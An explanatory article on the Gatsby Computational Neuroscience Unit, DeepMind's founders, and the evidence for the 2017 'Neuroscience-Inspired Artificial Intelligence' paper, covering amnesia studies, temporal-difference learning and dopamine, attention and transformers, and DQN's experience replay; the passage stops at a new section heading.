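# The Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit and DeepMind's Case for Neuroscience-Inspired AI

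## The Gatsby Unit and the founding of DeepMind, 1998 to 2012

The Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit is a research centre at University College London (UCL). Its members use mathematics and computer models to work out how brains compute. They also research machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg held research posts there around 2009, and in 2010 they founded the AI company DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014.

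In July 2017 Hassabis and three colleagues, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick, published "Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" in the journal *Neuron*. They argued that studying the brain would help researchers build general AI faster. Hassabis had made much the same case in 2010, while still a fellow at the unit, and by 2012 other scientists had given reasons to doubt it.

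An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, with connections of adjustable strength between them. Training changes those strengths until the network gives useful outputs, such as the right label for a photograph. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The hippocampus is a small curved structure on each side of the brain that people need to form memories of events and to imagine new scenes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, unlike a program that can only play chess.

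### The unit

The money came from the Gatsby Foundation, the charity of David Sainsbury, who was Britain's science minister when the unit opened. Hinde (1998), in *Pounds 10m centre to unlock brain's secrets*, reported a gift of £10 million and a plan to combine ideas from AI, neural networks and statistics in models of how the brain works. The theorists would also support UCL's experimental groups. When the unit opened, Times Higher Education reported that the gift would cover ten years and that the unit would employ 100 scientists and aim to take the lead in a field that the United States dominated.

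Four researchers came to start the Gatsby Unit. Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of neural networks, left the University of Toronto to head it. Zoubin Ghahramani, who worked on the statistics of learning, also came from Toronto. Li Zhaoping, a theorist of vision, came from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Peter Dayan came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his work on dopamine and on memory-based choice later supplied some of the 2017 paper's best evidence.

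The unit seems always to have had well under 100 people. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*, a profile by the institute that houses it, lists five faculty members, about ten postdoctoral researchers, about fifteen research students and five support staff, or about 35 people in total. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* puts the total at about 50, and the Sainsbury Family Charitable Trusts' *Neuroscience* puts it at 60. The small size suited the funder, which wanted theorists who would talk to each other constantly. The teaching follows the same idea. Students take a single four-year PhD programme in computational neuroscience and machine learning, so those who come to study brains also learn how to build learning programs, and vice versa.

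All four founders have since left. Hinton returned to Toronto in 2001, and Dayan took over as director. Ghahramani moved to Cambridge and later to Google. Dayan and Li went to Tübingen in Germany. The Sainsbury Family Charitable Trusts credit Hinton with dramatically advancing deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) during his time in London. That is generous, since he stayed about three years and the results that made deep learning famous came later, in Toronto.

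Today Maneesh Sahani directs the unit, and four of its six group leaders have "machine learning" in their job titles. Since 2015 the unit has shared a building with the experimental laboratories of the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation says that other institutions have copied the model.

### Hassabis and the amnesic patients

Hassabis came to neuroscience from video games. He had co-created the bestselling *Theme Park* at 17 and then run his own studio, Elixir, until 2005. He took his PhD between 2005 and 2009 at UCL's Institute of Neurology, under the memory researcher Eleanor Maguire. He then held a fellowship for 2009 and 2010, split between the Gatsby Unit, MIT and Harvard. The dates in Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis* show that he had finished his PhD before he joined the Gatsby Unit, which people often credit with his training.

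Hassabis's best-known work as a neuroscientist predates his time at the unit. Doctors had known for decades that people with damage to the hippocampus lose the ability to remember events. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) asked whether such people could still picture something that had never happened. Imagined scenes are easier to compare than memories, because an experimenter can ask everyone to imagine the same beach, while no two people have the same memories.

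The team tested five men with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain and ten healthy men, two matched to each patient on age, education and IQ. An interviewer read out ten short cues. Seven described ordinary settings, such as a beach, a museum and a pub, and three described possible future events, such as next Christmas. Each man described aloud what he imagined, with a card in front of him as a reminder. The interviewer could ask for more but could not introduce new details.

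The researchers then scored the richness of each scene from 0 to 60, combining the number of details, the man's own ratings, a measure of the scene's spatial coherence, and a scorer's judgement of its quality. Patients averaged 27.5 and controls 45.1. The groups differed more sharply in spatial coherence. After each scene, the men picked out statements that fitted it, such as that they had seen the whole scene or only a collection of separate images. On the index built from those answers, patients averaged 0.10 and controls 3.68.

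The patients still knew what a beach contains and could name relevant things, but they lacked a setting to put them in. They did not find the task harder than the controls did, or feel less present in the scene. The team also gave one patient photographs, sounds and smells, and his scores did not improve. That counts against the idea that he simply could not recall the elements of a scene, though the evidence comes from only one patient.

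Hassabis and colleagues proposed that memory and imagination both depend on the hippocampus to supply the space into which the details of a scene fit. Remembering a day at the seaside would then involve rebuilding a scene, much as imagining one does. On the traditional account, the hippocampus holds memories of events for a while and the cortex, the brain's outer layer, gradually takes them over. The cortex also holds general knowledge of beaches and pubs, so a person without a working hippocampus should still be able to invent a beach, but four of the five patients could not do so properly. The result was suggestive for somebody who wanted to build thinking machines, because it tied a store of past experience to the ability to simulate events that have not happened. The journal *Science* counted the research among its top ten breakthroughs of 2007, according to the Royal Society's *Sir Demis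 Hassabis CBE FREng FRS*.

The evidence had weak points. The study had only five patients, and the main scorer knew who they were. A second scorer who did not know checked only two of the fifteen men. One patient, P01, did not fit the pattern, because he had dense amnesia yet imagined scenes as well as his controls. Hassabis and colleagues suggested that enough of his hippocampus still worked for him to do this. They also cited his case against a rival explanation, that patients fail because they have no recent memories to draw on, since P01 had lost his recent memories too and could still imagine scenes.

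Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, examined Jon, who had developmental amnesia, which begins early in life. Like P01, he had lost half the volume of both hippocampi, kept some activity in what remained, and could still construct scenes. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* described another case and presented a competing theory, that people imagine the future by recombining details of past experiences. Surviving tissue may well explain these exceptions to the theory that scene construction depends on the hippocampus. But the same explanation could be given for almost any exception who has some hippocampus left. The broader link between the hippocampus and imagination has held up better. A later review, *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, lists many patients with hippocampal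 damage who have severe trouble constructing fictional or future events.

### Legg on superintelligence

Legg started from mathematics. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), his doctoral dissertation at the University of Lugano, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent invented by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter had proved that AIXI converges on the best possible behaviour wherever a general agent can do so. It can't be built, however, because it needs infinite computing power.

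In the last chapter Legg asked how such a machine might actually be built. He considered scaling AIXI down, evolving an intelligence artificially, and simulating a brain. He thought simulating a brain was more feasible than its complexity suggests, because a simulation can work before anyone understands why, as long as the basic parts behave correctly and are connected in the right way. He also thought much of the brain was irrelevant to building an intelligent machine. The neocortex, which handles perception, language and planning, has nearly the same layered structure throughout, and when researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that visual cortex received sound, it learned to process sound. Legg took this as a hint that the neocortex uses one learning mechanism for most of its functions. He crudely estimated the brain's capacity at 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, about ten times that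 of the fastest supercomputer of 2008.

Legg also thought the brain was far from the limit of intelligence. Signals in a microchip travel about four million times faster than signals along a nerve fibre, and a machine can be as large as its owner can afford. He repeated the statistician I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". The result might be unprecedented prosperity or "a nightmare scenario". Legg did not claim to know the odds, but he argued that even a small probability was reason to prepare early, because ethical thinking moves slowly and it would be too late to start once such machines were obviously close.

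By October 2009 Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Unit. *Machine super intelligence 31st October* (2009), the notice for one of his talks, lists the questions he planned to discuss, including whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea and whether the brain can tell us anything useful for building an AI.

Legg became more specific about the danger after DeepMind was founded. In 2011 he answered Alexander Kruel's questions for the *Interview series on risks from AI* on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. He gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He has told TIME that he first made this forecast many years earlier. He also called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked about human extinction from badly done AI, he said that the chance of it within a year or so of human-level AI was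 "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that nobody had a good estimate. He doubted that abstract work on safety would get far until people had a more concrete idea of how an AGI would work, a reasonable view that also suited a company trying to build one.

### Was DeepMind founded at the unit?

Hassabis and Legg both held posts at the Gatsby Unit in the year or so before DeepMind began. Legg says in *From academia to industry* that he "left academia" to found DeepMind with Hassabis and Suleyman. The three planned to combine machine learning with systems neuroscience, which studies what brain systems compute and how, at a level above single cells and chemicals.

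DeepMind raised its money independently of the university. Sebastian Mallaby, who spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours for the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), described the fundraising in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel in San Francisco in 2010 at the Singularity conference, a gathering of AI enthusiasts. Without mentioning a company, he talked about chess and the balance between the bishop and the knight until Thiel, a strong player himself, invited him to his house the next day. Hassabis pitched the company there and raised $2 million for half of it. Mallaby calls the sum derisively small, but no other investor was willing to back a firm whose first product was more than a decade away.

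The common claim that DeepMind was "founded at" the Gatsby Unit is too strong. Two of the three founders had been based there for a time, and the company combined the same subjects as the unit. But the unit did not set up DeepMind, which was a private company with Californian funding. Hassabis also divided his fellowship among three institutions, and Suleyman was never a researcher at the unit.

In August 2010, days before the San Francisco conference, Hassabis gave an interview as a Gatsby research fellow and described the plan to build AGI as something "we" were doing at UCL, which helps explain the confusion.

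### Algorithms without the wiring

In that interview, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), Hassabis gave an early public statement of the idea behind the 2017 paper. He said that it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". By blueprint he meant the methods the brain uses to solve problems, not its wiring diagram. He wanted to find those methods and implement them in whatever form suited silicon. How neurons and synapses carry them out did not matter for this purpose.

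His main example was the step from perception to concepts. A program might learn to recognise an image, but no good algorithm existed for getting from images to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is. People do this, so the brain must have a way, and UCL's researchers could look for it with tools ranging from brain imaging to recordings of single cells. He cited HMAX, an object-recognition program that Tomaso Poggio at MIT had based on the visual system, as a model for this approach. He dismissed the big brain simulations of the day, such as the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, as at least 50 years away from producing AGI. Two years earlier, Legg had discussed Blue Brain as one of the more promising signs. The founders agreed that brains mattered but, at least in their public statements, differed about what to take from them.

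In 2012, the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, *Nature* printed four short essays on whether brains are a good model for intelligent machines. Brooks and Hassabis took opposite sides. Hassabis complained that AI researchers had mostly ignored the brain, and said neuroscience could help them in two ways. Discoveries such as grid cells, which animals use for navigation, might suggest new algorithms. And if neuroscientists found that the brain used an algorithm engineers already had, that would be a reason to think it belonged in a general AI system. The 2017 paper includes the same two arguments, under the names inspiration and validation. Hassabis also wanted AI researchers to run their own neuroscience experiments.

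Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that the exchange between neuroscience and AI had become circular. In 1936 Turing had based his theory of computation on a person calculating with pencil and paper. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as logic gates of the kind that such a computer could use. Computational neuroscientists then took the brain to be a computer, and now people proposed to model computers on that view of the brain. Brooks thought this would perpetuate the original picture's neglect of how animals respond to a changing world over long periods and alter it as they go. For example, the nest an insect helps to build changes what the insect does next.

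This objection challenges the assumption behind Hassabis's plan that the brain has algorithms to find. But Brooks admitted he had no better model and hoped that "brave and bright souls" would come up with one. Part of the objection also matters little to an engineer, who can use an incomplete description of the brain if it yields a program that works.

Dennis Bray, a Cambridge physiologist writing alongside Brooks and Hassabis, raised biological objections. He thought it naive to represent a synapse, which contains hundreds of different proteins, with a single line of code. Cells also store experience in their chemistry as well as in electrical signals. These are mostly objections to brain simulation, which Hassabis had rejected too. Bray even agreed that copper and silicon were the right materials for building cleverer machines, as opposed to reproducing a human brain. His example of Watson,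 the IBM computer that had beaten two human contestants on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, does bear on Hassabis's position, because Watson's internal workings owed nothing to the human brain.

Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, raised the objection that best fits Hassabis's version. Hassabis assumed that engineers could copy the brain's algorithms without its wiring, but Shashua argued that the wiring explains the algorithms. Signals in the brain are five or six orders of magnitude slower than in a processor, so the brain compensates with many layers working in parallel. Computers are faster and have vastly more memory, which makes other strategies sensible. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, examined some 200 million moves a second. Mobileye's pedestrian detector learned from millions of pictures,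 far more than a person needs, but Shashua did not see this as a defect, since a computer can process them. The brain may use a method because neurons are slow, so an engineer cannot tell from the kind of validation Hassabis wanted whether the method would also work well on a chip. Shashua still thought that an intimate understanding of how cognitive tasks work at the algorithmic level would let AI "grow in leaps and bounds".

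## The 2017 paper's argument, and its evidence from reinforcement learning and attention

Five years after the *Nature* essays, Hassabis returned to the subject with three co-authors and many more examples in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017). They argue that the number of possible designs for a thinking machine is vast, that probably very few of them would reach human-level general intelligence, and that the human brain is the only existing proof that such intelligence is possible. They conclude that AI researchers should study how the brain works and let it guide their search.

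This argument is sensible if working designs are rare, because a search for something rare should start near the one known example. But the paper gives no evidence that they are rare. It only calls this likely, and if many different designs would work, engineers could find one without studying the brain. The argument also doesn't show how much neuroscience is worth to an AI company, which could accept both premises and hire either two neuroscientists or fifty. The case therefore depends mostly on the paper's examples.

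All four authors worked at DeepMind. Hassabis and Botvinick also listed the Gatsby Unit as an affiliation, while Kumaran listed another UCL institute and Summerfield the psychology department at Oxford. Many of the AI systems they discuss are DeepMind's. The authors were well placed to know where the ideas behind those systems came from, but also had an interest in making the company's approach look good.

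### Inspiration, validation and Marr's levels

The 2017 paper describes the same two uses for neuroscience that Hassabis set out in 2012: inspiring new algorithms, and validating existing ones that are also found in the brain. It argues that validation should affect budgets too, because more engineering effort is likely to be worthwhile when an algorithm falls short of the required performance but is central to how the brain works.

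Whether neuroscience inspired an algorithm is mostly a historical question, and one can ask the inventor. It is harder to check whether neuroscience validated an algorithm. A good test would be a case where engineers kept working on a disappointing algorithm because the brain used it, and were later proved right.

In at least one case, engineers would have been wrong to reject a method for lack of biological validation. Backpropagation, the standard way to train networks with many layers, calculates how much each connection contributed to the final error and adjusts it accordingly. Hassabis and colleagues acknowledge that until recently it looked biologically implausible. It seemed to need feedback connections that exactly mirrored the forward ones, and error signals from units many layers away, whereas a synapse mostly responds to activity in the two neurons it joins. Engineers used it anyway,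 with great success. AI researchers later showed that random, fixed feedback connections can also work, which makes a biological version more plausible.

Like Hassabis in 2010, the authors want to borrow the brain's methods, not its wiring. They make this distinction more precise using a scheme from the British neuroscientist David Marr, who held that understanding a complex biological system requires explaining it at three levels. The computational level is the system's goal, the algorithmic level is the procedure for achieving it, and the implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. For a shop till, the goal is to add up prices, the procedure might be to add column by column and carry the tens, and the machinery might be cogs or a chip.

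Hassabis and colleagues focus on the top two levels and treat the machinery as less relevant. They call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement". Their programme therefore differs from the Blue Brain Project and from neuromorphic computing, which builds chips that imitate neural circuits. This focus does not address Shashua's 2012 objection that the brain may use certain procedures only because its machinery is slow.

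"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" defines neuroscience very broadly, as every field that studies the brain, the behaviour it produces or the mechanisms behind that behaviour, and explicitly includes psychology. This makes the thesis much easier to support, because an experiment on when dogs salivate counts as neuroscience even if nobody examines the dogs' brains.

Convolutional neural networks, which recognise objects in images, filter small patches of a picture and then pool the results. Hassabis and colleagues trace these operations to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from single cells in the visual cortex, published in 1959. They trace dropout, a training method that switches off a random subset of units for each example, to the randomness with which real neurons fire. But they concede that engineers have rarely found a finished solution in neuroscience, and have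 more often found good questions and first hints about mechanisms. Reinforcement learning is their most developed example of this kind of exchange.

### Learning from the next prediction

Ivan Pavlov trained dogs to expect food after a buzzer, and they began to salivate at the sound. If a trained dog then sees a light followed by the buzzer, it can come to respond to the light as well, even though food has never followed the light. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, and a learning rule that applies only when food arrives cannot explain it.

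Temporal-difference (TD) learning can. The learner keeps a value, V(s), for each situation s, which is its prediction of the total reward still to come. Whenever it moves from s to the next situation, s′, it changes the old prediction:

V(s) becomes V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is any reward received on the way. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets the size of each correction. The term in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner expected and what it then received or came to expect. The learner can use its own next prediction instead of waiting for the final outcome.

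In a hypothetical example, an animal sees cue A, then cue B, then gets a reward of 1. Every value starts at 0, with α set to 0.5 and γ set to 1.

| Trial | Error on moving from A to B | V(A) afterwards | Error at the reward | V(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.6875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

On the first trial only B gains value, because B was worth nothing when the animal moved from A to B. On the second trial B is worth 0.5, so A gains value too. With more trials both values approach 1 and the error at the reward shrinks towards zero. If nothing warns the animal that A is coming, the error moves to the moment A appears.

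The same rule explains the case of the dog and the light. If the buzzer is already worth 1, the first pairing of light and buzzer produces an error of 1 and raises the light's value to 0.5 without any food. The buzzer's value falls to 0.5 on that trial because no food follows.

According to Hassabis and colleagues, second-order conditioning was particularly important to the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto when they developed these methods in the 1980s. In their account, which the psychologist Samuel Gershman has since disputed, the idea passed from psychology to AI. It was certainly useful in AI. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes TD-Gammon, a program of the early 1990s that played backgammon against itself. It estimated its chance of winning from each position, and the prediction errors trained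 its neural network until it could compete with top human players. Related methods later contributed to DeepMind's Go program. But the idea came from research on animal behaviour, which counts as neuroscience only under the 2017 paper's wide definition.

### Dopamine

Dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain and send signals to many other areas. In the 1980s researchers knew that their firing was related to reward, but it also depended on what an animal saw or heard, and it changed with training. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained the pattern with temporal-difference (TD) learning. Dayan moved to London the next year to help start the Gatsby Unit.

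They used recordings from macaques. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports that 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded dopamine neurons behaved much as TD theory predicted. These neurons fired more after an unexpected reward, or an unexpected cue that predicted one. They did not respond to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. In the example above, these responses correspond to an error of 1 at the first reward, near 0 after long training, and below 0 if the experimenter then withholds the reward.

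This time the idea went from AI to neuroscience. Engineers already had TD learning, so the finding validated an existing algorithm. The validation is strong because nobody had designed the algorithm to match dopamine recordings. *AI and Neuroscience*, a DeepMind blog post by Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), describes the whole exchange as a "virtuous circle" from psychology to machine learning and back. Neuroscience gained more than AI did from this last step, since TD-Gammon was already a good player before 1997.

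DeepMind's researchers later repeated the step with a newer algorithm. Ordinary TD learning predicts only the average reward, while distributional reinforcement learning predicts the range of possible rewards and how likely each one is. It can do this with many predictors, each with its own learning rates for good and bad surprises. If a cue brings a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, a predictor with equal rates settles around 0.5. One that learns three times as fast from good surprises settles around 0.75, and one with the opposite bias settles around 0.25. Together, many predictors with different biases describe how likely each reward is.

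In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) asked whether dopamine neurons differ in this way. The team, which included Hassabis and Botvinick, reanalysed recordings that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had made from mice. In one task, six mice received liquid in amounts chosen at random from seven sizes between 0.1 and 20 microlitres. The team looked for each neuron's reversal point, the amount at which its response changed from negative to positive. On the standard theory, all dopamine neurons should have roughly the same reversal point.

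The neurons did not all respond alike to the same reward. When mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 fired significantly below it. Reversal points estimated from half the data predicted those from the other half, so the differences were not just noise. Neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones also tended to have higher reversal points, as the distributional theory requires. In a second task, with five other mice, smells signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of reward. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded to the 50 per cent smell in a significantly optimistic way, closer to their response to the 90 per cent smell, and 9 in a significantly pessimistic way. Chance would produce about 3 such neurons in total. The team could also reconstruct the approximate spread of rewards from the neurons' activity.

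The standard theory predicted none of this, so the new theory passed a real test. But the samples were small, and the team recorded too few neurons in most of the mice to look for differences within a single brain. In the mouse with the most neurons in the first task, 6 of 16 neurons fired above baseline for a 5-microlitre reward and five fired below it.

Lead researchers Dabney and Kurth-Nelson wrote in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (2020) that the discovery "validates distributional reinforcement learning" and gave them more confidence that AI research was on the right track. It's hard to see how this could make much difference to an engineer. By the team's own account, distributional methods could already double the performance of deep learning systems or more, and the researchers had looked for the algorithm in the brain because it worked so well in machines.

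### Later tests of the dopamine theory

Other scientists soon offered different explanations of the same recordings, and some doubted that the brain represents reward probabilities this way. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for better evidence in the striatum, the main target of the dopamine neurons. Uchida led this study too, so it was not an independent check. Mice learned that some smells predicted exactly 4 microlitres of water, while others predicted 2 or 6 with equal probability. The average was the same, and the mice licked equally in anticipation of either. A learner that tracks only averages should treat the two kinds of smell alike.

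In a preprint, Lowet and colleagues (2024) reported recordings of 13,997 neurons from 12 mice. Patterns of activity across the population of neurons in the striatum distinguished the certain reward from the variable one, and two smells that predicted the same rewards produced similar patterns. The evidence was clearer in the population than in single cells. Fewer individual neurons tracked variability than the team expected from the neurons' responses to smells alone. Destroying dopamine inputs to the striatum disrupted its information about the spread of rewards but not about their average. This experiment goes further than the 2020 study, which only analysed existing recordings.

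The idea from AI also led to new neuroscience experiments at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon, where researchers asked whether dopamine neurons might report an even richer set of errors than the DeepMind and Harvard teams had described (Champalimaud Foundation, 2025). In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) proposed that the neurons carry information about when rewards may come as well as how large they may be.

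Researchers still dispute the older claim that dopamine neurons signal TD errors at all. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that some think dopamine signals how novel or noticeable an event is, or helps animals learn by looking back from a reward to its causes. The best recent evidence for the TD account comes from another experiment by Uchida's team, described in Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*. The team used light to activate a type of neuron in the striatum whose activity reflects expected reward. The dopamine neurons fired in a burst and then, after a short delay, went quieter. In effect, they subtracted their earlier input from their current input, just as the TD error, when no reward arrives, is the new prediction minus the old one. The same response appeared in untrained mice, so the circuit seems able to make this calculation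 without training.

Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed a rival theory based on cause and effect, told Mesa that the result did not completely rule out his theory. The team had also not shown that activating the circuit changes an animal's choices. The theory that the brain uses TD learning has survived nearly thirty years of increasingly direct tests, which makes it the strongest case of validation in the 2017 paper. TD learning would still work in machines even if the theory about the brain turned out to be wrong.

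### Glimpses and weighted averages

Attention was the paper's first example from contemporary AI. Most image-recognition networks had processed every pixel at once with equal priority, whereas people and other primates shift their attention around a scene, processing one part at a time. In 2014 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind built a network that works in a similar way. At each step it samples a small patch of the image, called a "glimpse", which is most detailed at the centre, like the view from a retina. It combines this with information from earlier glimpses, then chooses where to sample next.

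Hassabis and colleagues report that this network could ignore irrelevant objects in cluttered scenes, and that the computation it needed grew only modestly with the size of the image. An extended version was more accurate and efficient than conventional networks at recognising several objects in one picture. The design clearly draws on research on vision, and includes an imitation retina.

The paper then discusses attention directed inwards, at the contents of memory. It describes this as a recent focus of neuroscience, citing a 2006 study, and says the idea "has also inspired work in AI". One of its examples is the machine translation system that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published in 2014.

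Earlier systems used one network to encode a sentence as a single fixed-length list of numbers and a second network to write the translation from that list. As the university course text *Attention* explains, accuracy collapsed as the input grew longer. Bahdanau's system kept a separate list of numbers for every word of the original. Before writing each new word, it scored all the original words for relevance, turned the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and took a weighted average of the lists. Suppose it is translating "the black cat" into French and is about to write "chat". If "the" and "black" score 0 and "cat" scores 2, the usual formula, softmax, gives "cat" a weight of about 0.79 and the other two about 0.11 each.

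This has little in common with taking glimpses. The glimpse network saves computation by leaving most of the image unexamined, while Bahdanau's system adds computation by examining every word of the original each time it writes a word. But averaging has a practical advantage. A small change in the scores makes a small change in the output, so backpropagation can train the whole system directly. Mnih's team had to use reinforcement learning to train the network's choices of where to look, because a jump from one patch of an image to another is all or nothing.

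### From Bahdanau to the transformer

Bahdanau's networks still read and wrote one word at a time, and each step could not start until the one before had finished. In June 2017, a month before the *Neuron* paper, researchers at Google published a design called the transformer in "Attention Is All You Need". Gundersen (2025), in *A History of Large Language Models*, stresses that they did not invent attention, but built a network that was in some sense "all attention", without the step-by-step reading.

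A transformer turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it compares that word's query with every word's key by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. It scales these scores and converts them into weights with softmax, then averages the values using those weights. In standard notation:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

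Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. Dividing by √d stops long queries and keys from producing extreme scores. In "Maria lent Tom her bike because he had missed the bus", training can give "he" a query that matches the key for "Tom", so that the network's representation of "he" includes information about Tom. A transformer runs several such comparisons side by side and repeats the process through many layers. It also needs added information about word order, which a weighted average ignores. Because it can process all the words of a training text at once, it suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Its central operation is the same weighted average that Bahdanau used for translation.

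Where Bahdanau got the idea therefore matters to the claim that attention came from neuroscience. In the SuperDataScience podcast episode *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*, Cho recalled that Bahdanau, then an intern in Bengio's Montreal laboratory, came in one morning with the idea and explained it step by step on paper. Bahdanau gave his own account in an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024. He had wanted the network to learn where to look in the original sentence as it translated. He traced this to translation exercises he did while learning English at school, when his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. Bengio introduced the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper.

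Bahdanau was writing ten years later, and Bengio may well have had psychology in mind when he chose the name. But neither Bahdanau nor Cho mentions any finding about the brain in his account. Hassabis and colleagues define neuroscience widely, as the work of fields that study the brain and behaviour, but even that definition doesn't cover a schoolboy noticing where his eyes go. They were right about the glimpse networks. For the kind of attention that led to the transformer, they cited a similar idea in neuroscience but gave no evidence that Bahdanau had drawn on it.

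## The paper's evidence from replay and memory

Attention was one of four examples from contemporary AI in the 2017 paper. The other three concerned memory: storing events, holding information during a task, and keeping old skills while learning new ones. Hassabis and Kumaran knew this field best, having studied amnesia together a decade earlier.

### Why a brain might need two memories

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly took a neural network that had already learned some facts about birds and fish and taught it about penguins, which are birds that swim but cannot fly. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned quickly but lost some of what it had learned about other animals. This loss of old learning during new training is called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing penguins in with the older examples slowed the learning but preserved the earlier facts.

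Encounters with penguins rarely come mixed with encounters with robins. The three researchers proposed that the brain does the mixing itself, using two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus records a new experience at once. It then replays the experience to the cortex many times, mixed with other memories, and the cortex adjusts its connections a little each time. Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence* (2016) adds that the animal can also use the hippocampal record immediately, before the cortex has learned from it.

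Recordings from rats fit this theory. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus each fire when the animal is in a particular spot, so they fire in sequence as it runs along a track. When the rat later rests or sleeps, the same cells fire again in much the same order, but faster. We would expect this replay if the theory were right, but it doesn't prove that the cortex learns from it.

The theory owed a lot to AI. Hassabis and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers who proposed it were trying to solve a known fault of artificial neural networks.

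### Replay in DeepMind's Atari player

DeepMind's best-known early program was the deep Q-network, or DQN. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2015) that it had learned 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console, from the screen and the score. They trained a new network for each game but kept the design and settings the same. In 29 of the games, DQN's score was more than 75 per cent of a professional games tester's.

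DQN uses Q-learning, a form of TD learning that gives a value to each action in a situation instead of to the situation as a whole. The network takes in the last four frames and puts out a value for every joystick action. Usually the program picks the action with the highest value, and occasionally it picks one at random to explore. As it plays, it repeats three steps:

1. It stores a record of what just happened: the situation s, the action a, the reward r and the next situation s′. It keeps records of the most recent million frames.
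2. It draws 32 records at random from the store.
3. For each record, it compares its current value for the action, Q(s, a), with a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. It then adjusts its connections to reduce the difference.

The random draw matters because successive frames are nearly identical. Thirty-two frames in a row from a game of Pong might all show the ball in the same corner, and would all change the network's connections in the same way. Training only on recent frames can also create a feedback loop. In Mnih and colleagues' example, a program that currently favours moving left gets most of its next experiences from the left of the screen. It then trains mostly on those, and its values can get stuck or grow without limit. Drawing from a large store mixes recent experiences with older ones and lets the program learn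 from each one several times.

DQN had a second stabiliser, a frozen copy of the network that calculated the targets and that the program refreshed only at intervals. The team removed each component in turn and trained the results for 10 million frames, a fifth of the full training run. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, gives the scores:

| Game | Replay and frozen copy | Replay only | Frozen copy only | Neither |
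|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 |
| Enduro | 1,006 | 831 | 142 | 29 |
| River Raid | 7,447 | 4,103 | 2,868 | 1,453 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 276 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 826 | 373 | 302 |

Without replay, the score fell by 97 per cent in Breakout and by 61 to 86 per cent in the other four games. Replay mattered more than the frozen copy in every game except Seaquest. The comparison may overstate the full design's advantage a little, since the team had chosen DQN's settings partly on three of these five games. But they tried three learning rates for each version, and tuning alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

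### Where replay came from

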